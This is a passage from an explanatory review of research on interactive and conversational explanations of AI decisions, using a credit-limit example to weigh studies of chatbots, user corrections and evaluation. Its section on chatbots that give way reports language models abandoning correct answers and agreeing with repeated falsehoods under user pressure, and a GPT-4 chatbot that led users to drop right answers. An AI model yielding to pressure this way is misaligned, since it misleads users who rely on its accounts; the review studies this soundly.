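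In the case where an unnoticed error does more harm, explanations become worthwhile if a designer helps people notice more than 40% of errors (d > 0.4), twice the original rate. The developer could instead make the explanations more accurate. If people still notice only 20% of errors, fewer than about 7.7% of explanations can be wrong. The critics who want to withhold explanations are therefore right about some cases, which others propose to change by improving the explanations or questioning them.

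Warning people that explanations may be wrong could raise d, but it could also make them reject right ones, as some participants did in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. Suppose a warning raises d from 0.2 to 0.5 but leads people to reject a fifth of the right explanations, which then do them no good. If an unnoticed error still causes a loss of 30, the average loss falls from 2.4 to 1.5. The average benefit also falls, from 1.8 to 1.44, so the explanations still aren't worth showing. They would be if the warning didn't make people reject right ones. A warning therefore needs to come with a way to tell right explanations from wrong ones.

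The calculation also leaves out the time people spend reading. In the first case, the explanations have a net benefit of 1.0, so they stop being worthwhile if the time spent reading one is worth more than that to the user. Reading time matters most when the benefit is small. In the study by Chen and colleagues, written reasons took extra time without significantly improving accuracy.

The same explanation can be worth showing to one person and not to another. A loan officer who knows the bank's rule would notice if a letter wrongly gave low income as the reason for a refusal, but an applicant would not, and might spend months trying to earn more. If customers who receive reasons complain less, the bank benefits from every convincing letter, including the wrong ones, while the applicant bears the harm. A bank that considered only its own interests could therefore decide to send explanations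 that leave its applicants worse off.

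## Whether asking questions corrects misunderstanding

People often don't notice when an explanation is wrong, and supporters of interactive explanation want to help by letting them ask questions about it. But someone can get a correct answer and keep the false belief that made them ask. Our applicant could ask and learn that clearing only the late payment won't help, yet still believe that an attribution predicts what a change will do, and misread the next attribution in the same way. Asking questions could also make people more confident without making them more accurate, so it matters how each experiment measured understanding.

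### Answers the explanation did not contain

Xuan and colleagues looked for this kind of misreading in interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Participants considered an applicant, Alex, who needed a score of 50 out of 100 for a higher credit limit and got 31 from a neural network. They saw three explanations of his score, one at a time: feature attributions, a counterfactual, and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how the score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed the same.

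For each explanation, the participants answered four questions. No single explanation could answer all four, but participants seldom said so. The table shows how many of the nine drew an answer from an explanation that could not support it:

| Question | Attributions | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest effect on the score? | Answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature raise or lower the score? | Answerable | 4 | 6 |
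| Would the score rise or fall if this feature increased? | 4 | 1 | Answerable |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 | Answerable | Answerable |

The participants generally understood what the explanations showed, but made mistakes when they filled in the rest with reasonable-sounding assumptions. One saw that three features had counted against Alex and concluded that he should raise their values because they were too low. But a feature can also count against an applicant because its value is too high, as credit utilisation often does. All nine participants judged which features mattered most by the shape of the ICE curves. A steep curve shows only that the score would change a lot if the feature changed, not how much the feature's current value contributed to the score of 31. All nine also assumed that the trends in Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

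Xuan and colleagues call an explanation "leaky" when it omits details people need to read it correctly. The term comes from software development, where it describes tools that are supposed to hide their inner workings but sometimes force users to know about them. Whether an explanation is leaky depends on what the reader wants to know. The same ICE curve can be fine for someone who wants to know what to change and leaky for someone who wants to know what mattered most. The nine interviews show how people come to misread explanations, but they are too few to establish how often it happens.

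### Why more explanations were not enough

The participants then saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the answer to every question. Many still relied on one favourite explanation for everything. One participant had ranked the features by their ICE curves, thought the attributions agreed, and took this to confirm that the curves showed importance. Another couldn't make sense of the attributions and ignored them.

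They then questioned a chatbot about one of the explanations. A language model identified what each person wanted to know, picked a suitable explanation method and ran it on the neural network. The chatbot made information easier to find, but participants often kept their misreadings. One participant thought that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and still thought so after reading the attributions. Another insisted, "I would rather use ICE to find the information".

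The chatbot had never told these people that their earlier inference was wrong. Research on learning suggests that people often keep a misconception after reading correct information, and are more likely to give it up if the text states the misconception, explains why it is wrong and offers a better alternative. Xuan and colleagues therefore added two steps to the chatbot and named the result the Explanation Navigator. When someone asks for information that the explanation on the screen cannot provide, the chatbot first tells them so and says why. It then gives an explanation that does provide the information.

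Suppose our applicant looks at the two attributions and asks whether clearing the late payment would get them halfway to approval. An ordinary chatbot might rerun the model and report an output of 0. The Navigator would first explain that the attributions divide up the current result and don't predict the effect of a change. It recognises such mismatches between question and explanation by consulting a prepared description of each explanation method, which covers what the method is for, how it works and what people wrongly infer from it, including the mistakes from the interviews.

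### The test with 316 people

The online study gave each participant either attributions or ICE curves. About a third of the participants saw the explanation with only a brief note on what it communicated. The others also had to ask a chatbot at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. One version of the chatbot only told people what the explanation could not show. The full Navigator also supplied a different explanation that showed the missing information.

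Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". These are the shares of those six that participants got right:

| What participants had used | Attributions | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation alone | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that stated the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
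| The full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full Navigator raised scores by 37.0 percentage points for attributions and 44.2 for ICE curves. Supplying the second explanation accounted for 16.0 and 26.3 of those points, respectively. All the differences were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the two explanations helps people see the limits of the first.

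Scores on the four questions that the explanation could answer also rose with the Navigator, from 67.6% to 80.4% for attributions and by 13.4 points for ICE curves, so people had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. The paper's overall scores are less reliable. For people who saw only attributions, scores of 67.6% on four questions and 28.7% on the other six give an overall score of 44.3%, but the paper reports 49.3%.

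Participants' own ratings hardly reflected what they had learned. The Navigator did not significantly change how easy they found the explanations to understand. People who had learned only about the limits of attributions understood the attributions better than people who saw them alone, but rated them as less detailed. A designer who relied on such ratings might have removed a useful warning.

Part of the improvement may be due to the instructions. Only the chatbot users were told to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and only they got sample questions about its limits. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study. The comparison between the two chatbots is more reliable, because both groups had the same instructions and took about the same time.

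No group in the online study used an ordinary chatbot, so the finding that such a chatbot doesn't reliably correct people comes only from the nine interviews. The study also didn't test people's understanding before they used the Navigator. The Navigator may have prevented misreadings more often than it corrected them, which would help a new applicant more than one who had already drawn the wrong conclusion. Participants took the test straight after using the chatbot. Even those with the full Navigator got more than a third of the "cannot tell" questions wrong. The study did not measure whether participants would follow wrong advice.

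### Better understanding and greater confidence

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, asked 120 people to choose the most accurate of three image-recognition networks. The networks gave the same answers for the images shown, so people had to judge them by their explanations, which came from LIME or from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that influenced the answer. Half the participants then had a text conversation with a human expert they believed was an AI system. A human expert might notice confusion that a chatbot would miss. The other half spent 15 minutes rereading an explanation. Everyone then repeated the test.

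With LIME, the share of correct choices rose from 38% to 53% after a conversation with an expert, and from 37% to 40% after rereading. With Grad-CAM, it rose from 82% to 92% after the conversation and fell from 81% to 79% after rereading. For both methods, the conversation improved scores by about 12 percentage points more than rereading did.

People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor predictor of how often they chose the right network. After the conversation, those who had discussed LIME rated their understanding at 5.30 out of 7 on average, up from 4.03, and trusted LIME more, but they still chose the wrong network almost half the time. Those who had discussed Grad-CAM chose correctly 92% of the time, yet their average rating was only slightly higher, at 5.43.

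The comparison with rereading also gives conversation an advantage, because many participants asked the expert about the basics of machine learning or how the explanation method worked, and a good written introduction could have covered much of that. Zhang and colleagues had picked images for which the better networks had more sensible explanations, so choosing the most sensible-looking explanation was a good strategy. That strategy would not be good if an explanation were plausible but unfaithful.

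Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (2024) by offering both groups the same kinds of explanation. Participants predicted whether a model would put a person's income above or below $50,000. One group read a report containing all the explanations, and the other chose questions from a list and saw the answers in a chat window. The group that chose questions predicted the model's outputs better afterwards (p = 0.004). The published statistics imply that a randomly chosen member of that group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the other about 65% of the time. But the two groups did not differ significantly in confidence or in how well they thought they understood the model.

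The final analysis included only 107 of the 200 people recruited. The researchers had added a random feature that never affected the prediction, and they excluded anyone who used it to justify an answer in the final test. They meant to catch people who weren't paying attention, but they could also have removed people who had misunderstood the explanations. If one format led to more of these misunderstandings than the other, the exclusions would have distorted the comparison.

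Mindlin and colleagues built on TalkToModel, a system that Slack and colleagues published in 2023. It translates questions in ordinary language into operations that it runs on the model. Later papers describe its evaluation differently. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) lists it among early studies suggesting that conversation helps people answer questions about a model faster and understand it better than static interfaces do. Mindlin and colleagues write that users preferred TalkToModel to a dashboard but that nobody had rigorously tested whether it improved their understanding. Finding answers faster with the tool is useful, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than performance on a test without the tool, like the one Xuan and colleagues gave.

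*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compares a chatbot with a dashboard and notes that such comparisons are still scarce. It describes an earlier study in which 30 healthcare professionals reported that conversation helped them understand a model's assessments. The paper recommends testing accuracy as well as asking people how much they trust the system.

People can also interact with explanations without having a conversation. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people mock explanations from a model that identifies birds. Some explanations were static. Others let people hide less important details, point at a part of the bird to see its name, or edit the picture and watch the prediction and explanation change. People's ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions.

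Their behaviour showed benefits that the ratings didn't. Sixteen participants were confused by a static chart that crossed out some of the bird's features. Six of them corrected their misreading without a chatbot to detect it, by editing the picture, for example changing the colour of a body part and watching the chart. But 12 participants found the editing overwhelming, and each picture had 64 possible versions. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that people might keep editing until the explanation seems to confirm what they already believed.

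### When the advice is wrong

Someone may understand a model better and still follow its bad advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people assessed ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other four could also consult five explanation methods, one group through a dashboard and three through different chatbots. The first chatbot offered set questions, the second did the same but steered people towards the features they had given as reasons for their first decision, and the third used GPT-4 and let people type any question.

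| Help with the AI's advice | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Changed a wrong answer when the AI was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Chatbot with set questions | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Chatbot that addressed people's reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% |

All four groups that saw explanations gave up right answers significantly more often than the group that saw only the advice. People using the GPT-4 chatbot did so significantly more often than people using the dashboard, but the chatbot with set questions did not differ significantly from the dashboard. People using the GPT-4 chatbot took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people who gave up more right answers also tended to correct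 more wrong ones.

The AI was wrong about three times in ten, so each person had few chances to resist bad advice. The researchers added the GPT-4 chatbot as a follow-up they had not preregistered, so that result especially needs repeating. Still, the fall from 57% to 11% is a serious reason for caution about chatbots that help people understand AI advice.

The abstract reports that conversation gave users a better understanding than the dashboard, but the paper's results don't support this. Users' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two chatbots with set questions. On the objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three groups that received explanations.

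That measure compared the features a person gave as reasons for their decision with those SHAP ranked highest. It is a questionable test of understanding, because someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would score low. Disagreement probably doesn't explain the low scores in the GPT-4 group, though, since its members ended up agreeing with the AI in 89% of cases.

### Why the results differ

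Side by side, the five comparisons of interactive and static explanation conflict less than their headlines suggest:

| Experiment | Compared with | Tested understanding | Self-reported understanding | Following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | The explanation alone | Better | No clear change | No test |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rereading for 15 minutes | Better | Better | No test |
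| Mindlin and colleagues | A report with every explanation | Better | No clear change | No test |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Static explanations | No test | No clear change | No test |
| He and colleagues | A dashboard | Worse with GPT-4 | No clear change with set questions | More often with GPT-4 |

The loan experiment was the only one that measured how people responded to wrong advice, and it had the most discouraging results. Its task was also different. Mindlin and colleagues told people to predict what the model would do, so they had to study how it behaved, whereas people assessing loans could just accept the AI's advice. They also had no good way to check that advice, since none of the five explanation methods could show whether an applicant would repay. Asking more questions teaches people more about the model, which may make its advice more convincing without showing whether it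 is right.

In the income experiment, the people who understood the model best asked more often what would happen if a single feature changed. The number of questions a person asked about particular features correlated strongly with their understanding (r = 0.51). This doesn't prove that the questions caused the improvement, since people who were already doing well may have known what to ask. Both the highest and lowest scorers rated questions about changing a single feature as the least useful. If those questions do help, a system that leaves the choice to users will often let them skip the ones they need.

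Answers computed from the model being explained don't always improve users' understanding. The Navigator and the GPT-4 chatbot in the loan experiment both used a language model to choose an explanation method, ran that method on the model being explained, and put the result into words, but only the Navigator improved understanding. The language model can also choose the wrong method. In a sample of 100 questions to the Navigator, it chose an appropriate method 83 times. For the other 17, a user could have received an accurate answer to a different question.

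The wording of an answer can also affect how much people rely on it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* compared predictions alone with predictions that came with text of varying persuasiveness. People followed the AI more often when the text was neutral or mildly persuasive, but the effect weakened when the text was extremely persuasive. He and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's fluent answers similarly gave people an illusion of understanding, but their experiment didn't isolate the effect of fluency.

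Extra time seems to help only if people spend it on something that could show them they are wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave people who reread an explanation as much time as the average conversation took, but these people barely improved. People with the GPT-4 chatbot spent nearly twice as long as those with the dashboard and did no better.

The Navigator was designed to treat a question as a possible sign of a misunderstanding. The chatbot that addressed people's reasons in the loan experiment compared the features a person had relied on with those the model used, so it detected disagreement with the model rather than misunderstanding. When the model is wrong, a person who disagrees may be right, and telling them how the model assessed the case could talk them out of a correct answer. That chatbot did not significantly improve people's trust or reliance compared with the one that only offered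 set questions.

Even the Navigator can respond to a misunderstanding only if the user asks something that reveals it. Participants in the study had to ask at least ten questions, but an applicant who feels sure of a misreading may not ask any. The study also mostly tested misreadings that the interviews had already found, so the Navigator may be less helpful with mistakes not covered in its descriptions of the explanation methods.

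The Navigator also checks whether an explanation is the right kind to answer a question, but not whether it is true. If the bank's attributions wrongly gave low income as the main reason for a refusal, and the applicant asked whether income was the main reason, the Navigator would treat this as a question that attributions can answer and would confirm the mistake.

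## Whether users' corrections improve the system

A loan officer who knows the bank's rule would notice if a letter wrongly gave low income as the reason for a refusal, but objecting does no good unless it changes the explanation, the model or a later decision. Asking a question doesn't change the model, so researchers have also built systems that learn from users' corrections.

A system that learns from users' corrections can come to agree with them more often without becoming more accurate. For someone sorting their own email, agreement and accuracy are the same, because they decide what belongs in each folder. But whether a customer repays a loan doesn't depend on what the loan officer believes, so the officer's correction could make the bank's model agree with the officer more often and predict repayment less well.

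### Editing the words behind a prediction

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a prototype that sorts email into two folders and shows which words it used. The user can add or remove words, or drag a bar to change how much a word counts, and the predictions update at once. Kulesza and colleagues call this exchange explanatory debugging.

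It works because the model is simple enough for the explanation to show the model's own terms. EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which compares how common a message's words are in each folder. It estimates the probability of word n in folder c as

Pr(w_n | c) = (p_nc + F_nc) / (Σ_x p_xc + Σ_x F_xc),

where F_nc is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, p_nc is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, usually 1, and the sums run over all the words in use. Dragging a word's bar upwards increases p_nc.

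Suppose the system uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in each folder, and "ice" occurs twice in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. With one imaginary occurrence of each word added to each folder, the probability of "ice" is 3/50 = 0.06 for hockey and 1/50 = 0.02 for baseball, so each "ice" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by 3. If the user raises the imaginary occurrences of "ice" in the hockey folder from 1 to 6, its hockey probability becomes 8/55, or about 0.145, and each "ice" multiplies the odds by about 7.

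Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. The classifier started with five labelled messages about each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty participants used EluciDebug, while the other 37 saw no explanations and could only label messages. The table gives average results, with accuracy measured by F1 score. This score combines the share of the classifier's positive verdicts that are right with the share of real positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.

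| | EluciDebug | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score with the small set of words used in the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People who could edit a classifier's reasons in EluciDebug built better classifiers during the session than people who could only label messages, and scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. But when the researchers later retrained the classifiers on every word, the label-only group's classifiers were better, because that group had supplied almost four times as many labels. When the researchers compared equal numbers of actions, the label-only group never did better. Editing reasons is therefore most useful when labelled examples are scarce. It can also distract people from labelling, and three EluciDebug users labelled nothing.

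The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of seeing the reasons from the benefit of editing them. The task was also one in which most people can recognize a relevant word when they see it. Kulesza and colleagues warn that feedback can make predictions worse. They gave EluciDebug an unlimited undo button for this reason, but it helps only users who notice that the predictions have become worse.

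### Penalising the wrong reasons

A neural network has no separate setting for each word that users can adjust, so corrections have to be made through training. In explanatory interactive learning, the system shows a user some predictions with explanations, the user marks features that the model shouldn't be using, and the system retrains the model to rely on those features less.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) gave a way to do this in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and they added a penalty for using marked features:

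L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here n runs over the training cases, k over the possible classes and d over the features. In the first term, y_nk is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 if not, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives that class, so the term is large when the model gives wrong answers. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if the user has marked feature d as irrelevant to case n and 0 if not. The derivative, written with ∂, measures how much the model's log probabilities change when the value x_nd of that feature changes slightly. The last term discourages large values of the model's weights, θ_i. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

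Suppose the bank trains a new model to predict repayment from two features, a clean payment record (x₁) and the branch where the customer applied (x₂). In the training data, nearly all the customers with clean records happened to use the same branch, so the data barely show which feature matters. The model's probability of repayment is

ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)).

A loan officer marks the branch as irrelevant. For this model, the derivative for the branch works out as (1 − 2ŷ)θ₂. Take a customer who repaid and has x₁ = x₂ = 1, set λ₁ to 1, and ignore the last term. Two versions of the model compare as follows:

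| | Relies mostly on the branch | Relies on the payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on payment record, θ₁ | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Weight on branch, θ₂ | 1.0 | 0 |
| Probability of repayment, ŷ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Loss from the answer, −log ŷ | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Derivative for the branch | −0.60 | 0 |
| Penalty (the derivative squared) | 0.37 | 0 |
| Total loss | 0.59 | 0.22 |

Both versions make the same prediction, so ordinary training does not favor either one for this customer. With the penalty, training selects the version that ignores the branch.

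Ross and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. They put a grey square in a corner of each picture. In the training pictures the square's shade gave away the digit, but in the test pictures the shade was random. A network trained normally got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% on a test without the squares. Penalising the use of the squares overcame the problem. This was a real improvement in reading digits, because the shades in the test pictures didn't give away the answer. But the researchers had planted the squares themselves and knew exactly what to mark. Users may not give such accurate feedback, so the result shows only what correct feedback can do.

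The method can also need a lot of feedback. In a simpler test with small coloured images, moving a network from one rule to another took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some of them.

When nobody knows the right reasons in advance, Ross and colleagues suggest training a model, marking the features it relied on most, and training another to avoid them. Repeating this produces several models that are about equally accurate for different reasons, and an expert chooses among them. With the coloured images, the first two models learned the two rules the researchers had built into the data, and the third did no better than guessing.

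### Correcting an explanation that misses the real basis

Ross and colleagues state that their method depends on explanations that faithfully describe the model's behaviour. If an explanation is unfaithful, a user may correct a fault the model doesn't have or miss a real one.

In one of their own tests, for example, they attached measurements of iris flowers to medical data on breast tumours and trained a network to classify the tumours. It got 92% right on average, but only 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so it was evidently using them. Yet LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour data. A doctor who reviewed that explanation would have had no reason to mark the flowers as irrelevant, and the network would have gone on using them. Explanations computed from the network's derivatives revealed the problem, and penalising those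 derivatives fixed it.

Derivatives can also miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose a network reproduces the bank's original rule, with an output that is flat except near the two cut-offs. Our applicant is well past both, so a slight change in utilisation has no effect on the output and the derivative is 0. If a loan officer marked utilisation as irrelevant for this applicant, the penalty would already be 0 and training would change nothing, even though the rule tests utilisation. Ross and colleagues recognise that derivatives for relevant features are often small far from a model's decision boundary, which is one reason they penalise the use of irrelevant features rather than try to force the use of relevant ones.

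### Revising rules and arguments

Belief revision is a theory in logic of how to add new information to a set of beliefs without contradiction. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (Rago and Martinez, 2024) proposes using it for users' feedback. The paper represents what is known about a model as a set of rules, some recording individual decisions and others summarising the model's general behaviour. The system should add a user's feedback as another rule, then remove any contradictions while losing as little information as possible.

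Suppose one of the general rules is "refuse if utilisation is high". A loan officer adds "increase the limit if utilisation is high and the payment record is clean". The two rules conflict for customers with high utilisation and clean records. Rago and Martinez would resolve the conflict differently depending on who gives the feedback and when:

| Stage | Which takes priority | What could happen to the two rules |
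|---|---|---|
| A developer is debugging the model | The feedback | The officer's rule stays, and the old rule shrinks to "refuse if utilisation is high and there is a late payment" |
| A small group is evaluating the model before release | Neither | The system may modify either rule, or both |
| Many people are using the released model | The existing rules | The old rule stays, and the system rejects or narrows the officer's rule |

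Rago and Martinez warn that a system could introduce bias if it accepted a user's rule for only one part of a population, such as an ethnic minority.

More importantly, all these revisions change the logical description of the model, not the model itself. In the developer's case, the description now says that a customer with high utilisation and a clean record gets an increase, but the model still refuses them. Rago and Martinez suggest measuring this gap by taking the known cases a rule covers and calculating the share in which the model's decision matches the rule. If the bank has records of 40 such customers and the model refused them all, the officer's rule scores 0 out of 40. A large gap could be a sign to developers that the model needs retraining. Until they retrain it, the officer's correction has made the explanation less faithful to the model.

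Another formal approach, argumentation, lets a user attack one reason and then recomputes the conclusion. A simple version accepts an argument if it has defeated attackers or none at all, and defeats an argument if an accepted one attacks it. Take a customer with a clean payment record and these three arguments:

- A: The bank should refuse the increase, because high utilisation is a sign of risk.
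- B: Utilisation was high for only one month, because of a house move. This attacks A.
- C: The bank's records show high utilisation for six months. This attacks B.

With argument A alone, the conclusion is to refuse. If the customer adds B, nothing attacks B, so it is acceptable and defeats A, leaving no case for refusal. If the bank then adds C, which defeats B, A no longer has an undefeated attacker and the conclusion is again to refuse.

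Unlike the question-and-answer systems, which left users unable to argue back, this method lets them enter the house move as an argument. But the conclusion depends on which arguments people enter, whether or not they are true. If B is false and nobody checks the bank's records, the method overturns a sound refusal. A new conclusion also affects the customer only if the bank uses the arguments to make its decision or a member of staff acts on them.

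### When users correct what was right

Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* that uninformed feedback can make a model worse. They also endorse a principle from Kulesza and colleagues that systems should always honour feedback, because people who feel ignored stop giving it. When a user is wrong, following this principle conflicts with keeping the model accurate.

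In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of people's corrections. In two experiments, 713 people saw blurred photographs, each with a face in it and a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, so the experiments tested the feedback but not its effect on a model.

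The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the order of right and wrong boxes affected people's corrections. In the first experiment, the share of right boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. The order made little difference to people's final boxes, which covered 75% or 76% of the face on average in all three groups. Those who saw most of the errors early agreed slightly less with wrong boxes on difficult pictures. A second experiment, in which the share changed between two sessions, also found at most small effects.

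Pesenti and colleagues describe the feedback as generally satisfactory, but their figures show that people also made some correct explanations worse. When a box was already right, confirming it would have given 100% coverage of the face. People averaged 80%, and only 67% on difficult pictures, because they moved some of these boxes off the face. Wrong boxes covered at most a quarter of the face, and people's corrections raised the average to 69%.

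The corrections helped overall because the classifier made so many mistakes. Its boxes covered 65% of the face on average, and people raised this to 76%. If people did equally well with a better classifier that made the same mix of errors, accepting every correction would make the results worse once more than about 74% of its boxes were right. The blur and the time limit made people likely to make mistakes, so this threshold should be higher for people who can see clearly and take their time.

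Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found in 2020 that people who could correct a model trusted it less and thought it less accurate, according to Pesenti and colleagues. Lower trust may be reasonable while the model's faults remain. But if the corrections work and trust stays low, people may reject improved advice.

A system can also question a correction before accepting it. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called Frank. When a user's new example seems to contradict an earlier one, Frank shows both and asks the user to think again. A loan officer who approves a customer after refusing a nearly identical one last week might realise that one decision was a mistake, or might know of a difference that justifies both. Dix and colleagues propose letting the user state that difference so the system can learn from it. However, Frank compares a new judgment only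 with the user's own earlier ones, so it won't detect a mistake that the officer makes every time.

### Chatbots that give way

A chatbot can revise an explanation without being retrained. Suppose it correctly tells our applicant that clearing the late payment won't be enough. The applicant replies that each problem accounts for half of the refusal, so clearing one must help. If the chatbot apologises and agrees, its explanation becomes less accurate and closer to the applicant's view, while the bank's model stays the same.

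Researchers have measured this tendency mainly with factual answers. Stuff (2026) published a researcher's account of a three-step test. A language model first writes true and false statements about a subject such as a film, then judges in a separate conversation which are true. Finally, the researchers challenge it with its own false statements. Models sometimes accepted statements they had already identified as false. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a summary from the Rochester Institute of Technology, notes that models often mixed accurate historical details into invented scenes. Those details made the scenes more believable, so a person who pushes a chatbot into a mistake may also receive a convincing justification for it.

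*Fallibility, Persuadability, and Correctability of Large Language Models Under Sustained Conversational Misinformation Pressure*, a paper by Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* that drew press coverage in 2026, tests how chatbots respond to repeated falsehoods. According to Financial Express, the researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated some of them up to 50 times in a conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 at first but accepted 18 of those after 50 repetitions. In 34 of 100 sequences, it switched back and forth. Across seven models, agreement with repeated false statements ranged from about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5.

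The models differ so much that chatbots must be able to avoid giving way to repetition. All seven models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. Kelley's *Study*, the University of Arizona's account of the research, also reports that all seven did worse on obscure topics. An individual's credit decision is about as obscure as a topic can be, since nothing in a model's training data would help it resist a confident applicant.

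Kelley also reports that four of the models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. According to Financial Express, the researchers showed them their mistaken responses in new conversations. The models may have been able to identify the errors all along when the repeated claims were absent. If so, starting a new conversation could be a better way to check a chatbot's explanation than arguing with the chatbot.

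Tan and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion over several turns in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, and found that GPT-4o got only 27.32% of questions right on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, under sustained misleading persuasion. They also tested persuasion towards the right answer, because a model that never changed its answer would resist valid corrections too. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) focuses on consistency over successive questions and argues that early changes of answer can matter more than later ones in high-stakes settings. Consistency alone isn't enough, though, since a model can stick to a wrong answer.

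A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what a good chatbot would have to do. Suppose users challenge 100 answers, and they are right in 30 cases and the chatbot is right in the other 70:

| How the chatbot responds | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives way half the time, whoever is right | 15 | 35 | −20 |
| Always gives way | 30 | 70 | −40 |
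| Gives way to 80% of right challenges and 10% of wrong ones | 24 | 7 | +17 |

If the chatbot can't tell good challenges from bad ones, giving way to users helps only when they are right more often than it is. Simply training it to be firmer would avoid the losses in the middle rows but also give up the gains in the last row. MIT ILP's *Validating LLM Output?* describes research that found the opposite failure, in which generative AI increased the rhetorical pressure on users who questioned its output.

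The chatbot can answer questions about what the bank's model would do by running the model, rather than by judging who is more persuasive. For a clean payment record and high utilisation, the output will be 0 however often the applicant insists otherwise. The chatbot could still misreport that result under pressure, so the bank would need to display the output separately from the chatbot's text.

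## How to evaluate an explanation that can change

A bank that lets applicants question or correct its explanations needs to find out whether doing so helps them. The obvious way is to try the system on applicants, but researchers who propose explanation methods seldom test them on people.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried to count how many papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, but only 253 had a phrase such as "human experiment" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253, and a paper passed if it reported any experiment that tested its explanations on people. Claiming to be explainable by design or comparing explanations with human labels was not enough.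 The team set aside 16 papers as off topic, and 128 of the other 237 passed, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

The true share is probably higher. The search did not include "user study" or "participants", so it would have missed many papers that describe their experiments in those terms. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users, still a minority.

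The evaluations were also easy to pass. Some only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones that had grammatical errors or flawed logic. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part.

Studies that involve users have mostly tested explanations that don't change. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) lists 53 publications up to May 2022. The explanations were static in 28 of them, and only two let people converse with the system.

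### What the usual measures miss

A fidelity score measures how closely an explanation matches the model, often as the share of cases in which they give the same output. The bank's rule has four possible cases. The linear approximation based on the nearest single changes matches the rule in three of them, and the averaged approximation matches it in two. The first therefore gets the higher score, even when an applicant asks a question that only the second answers correctly.

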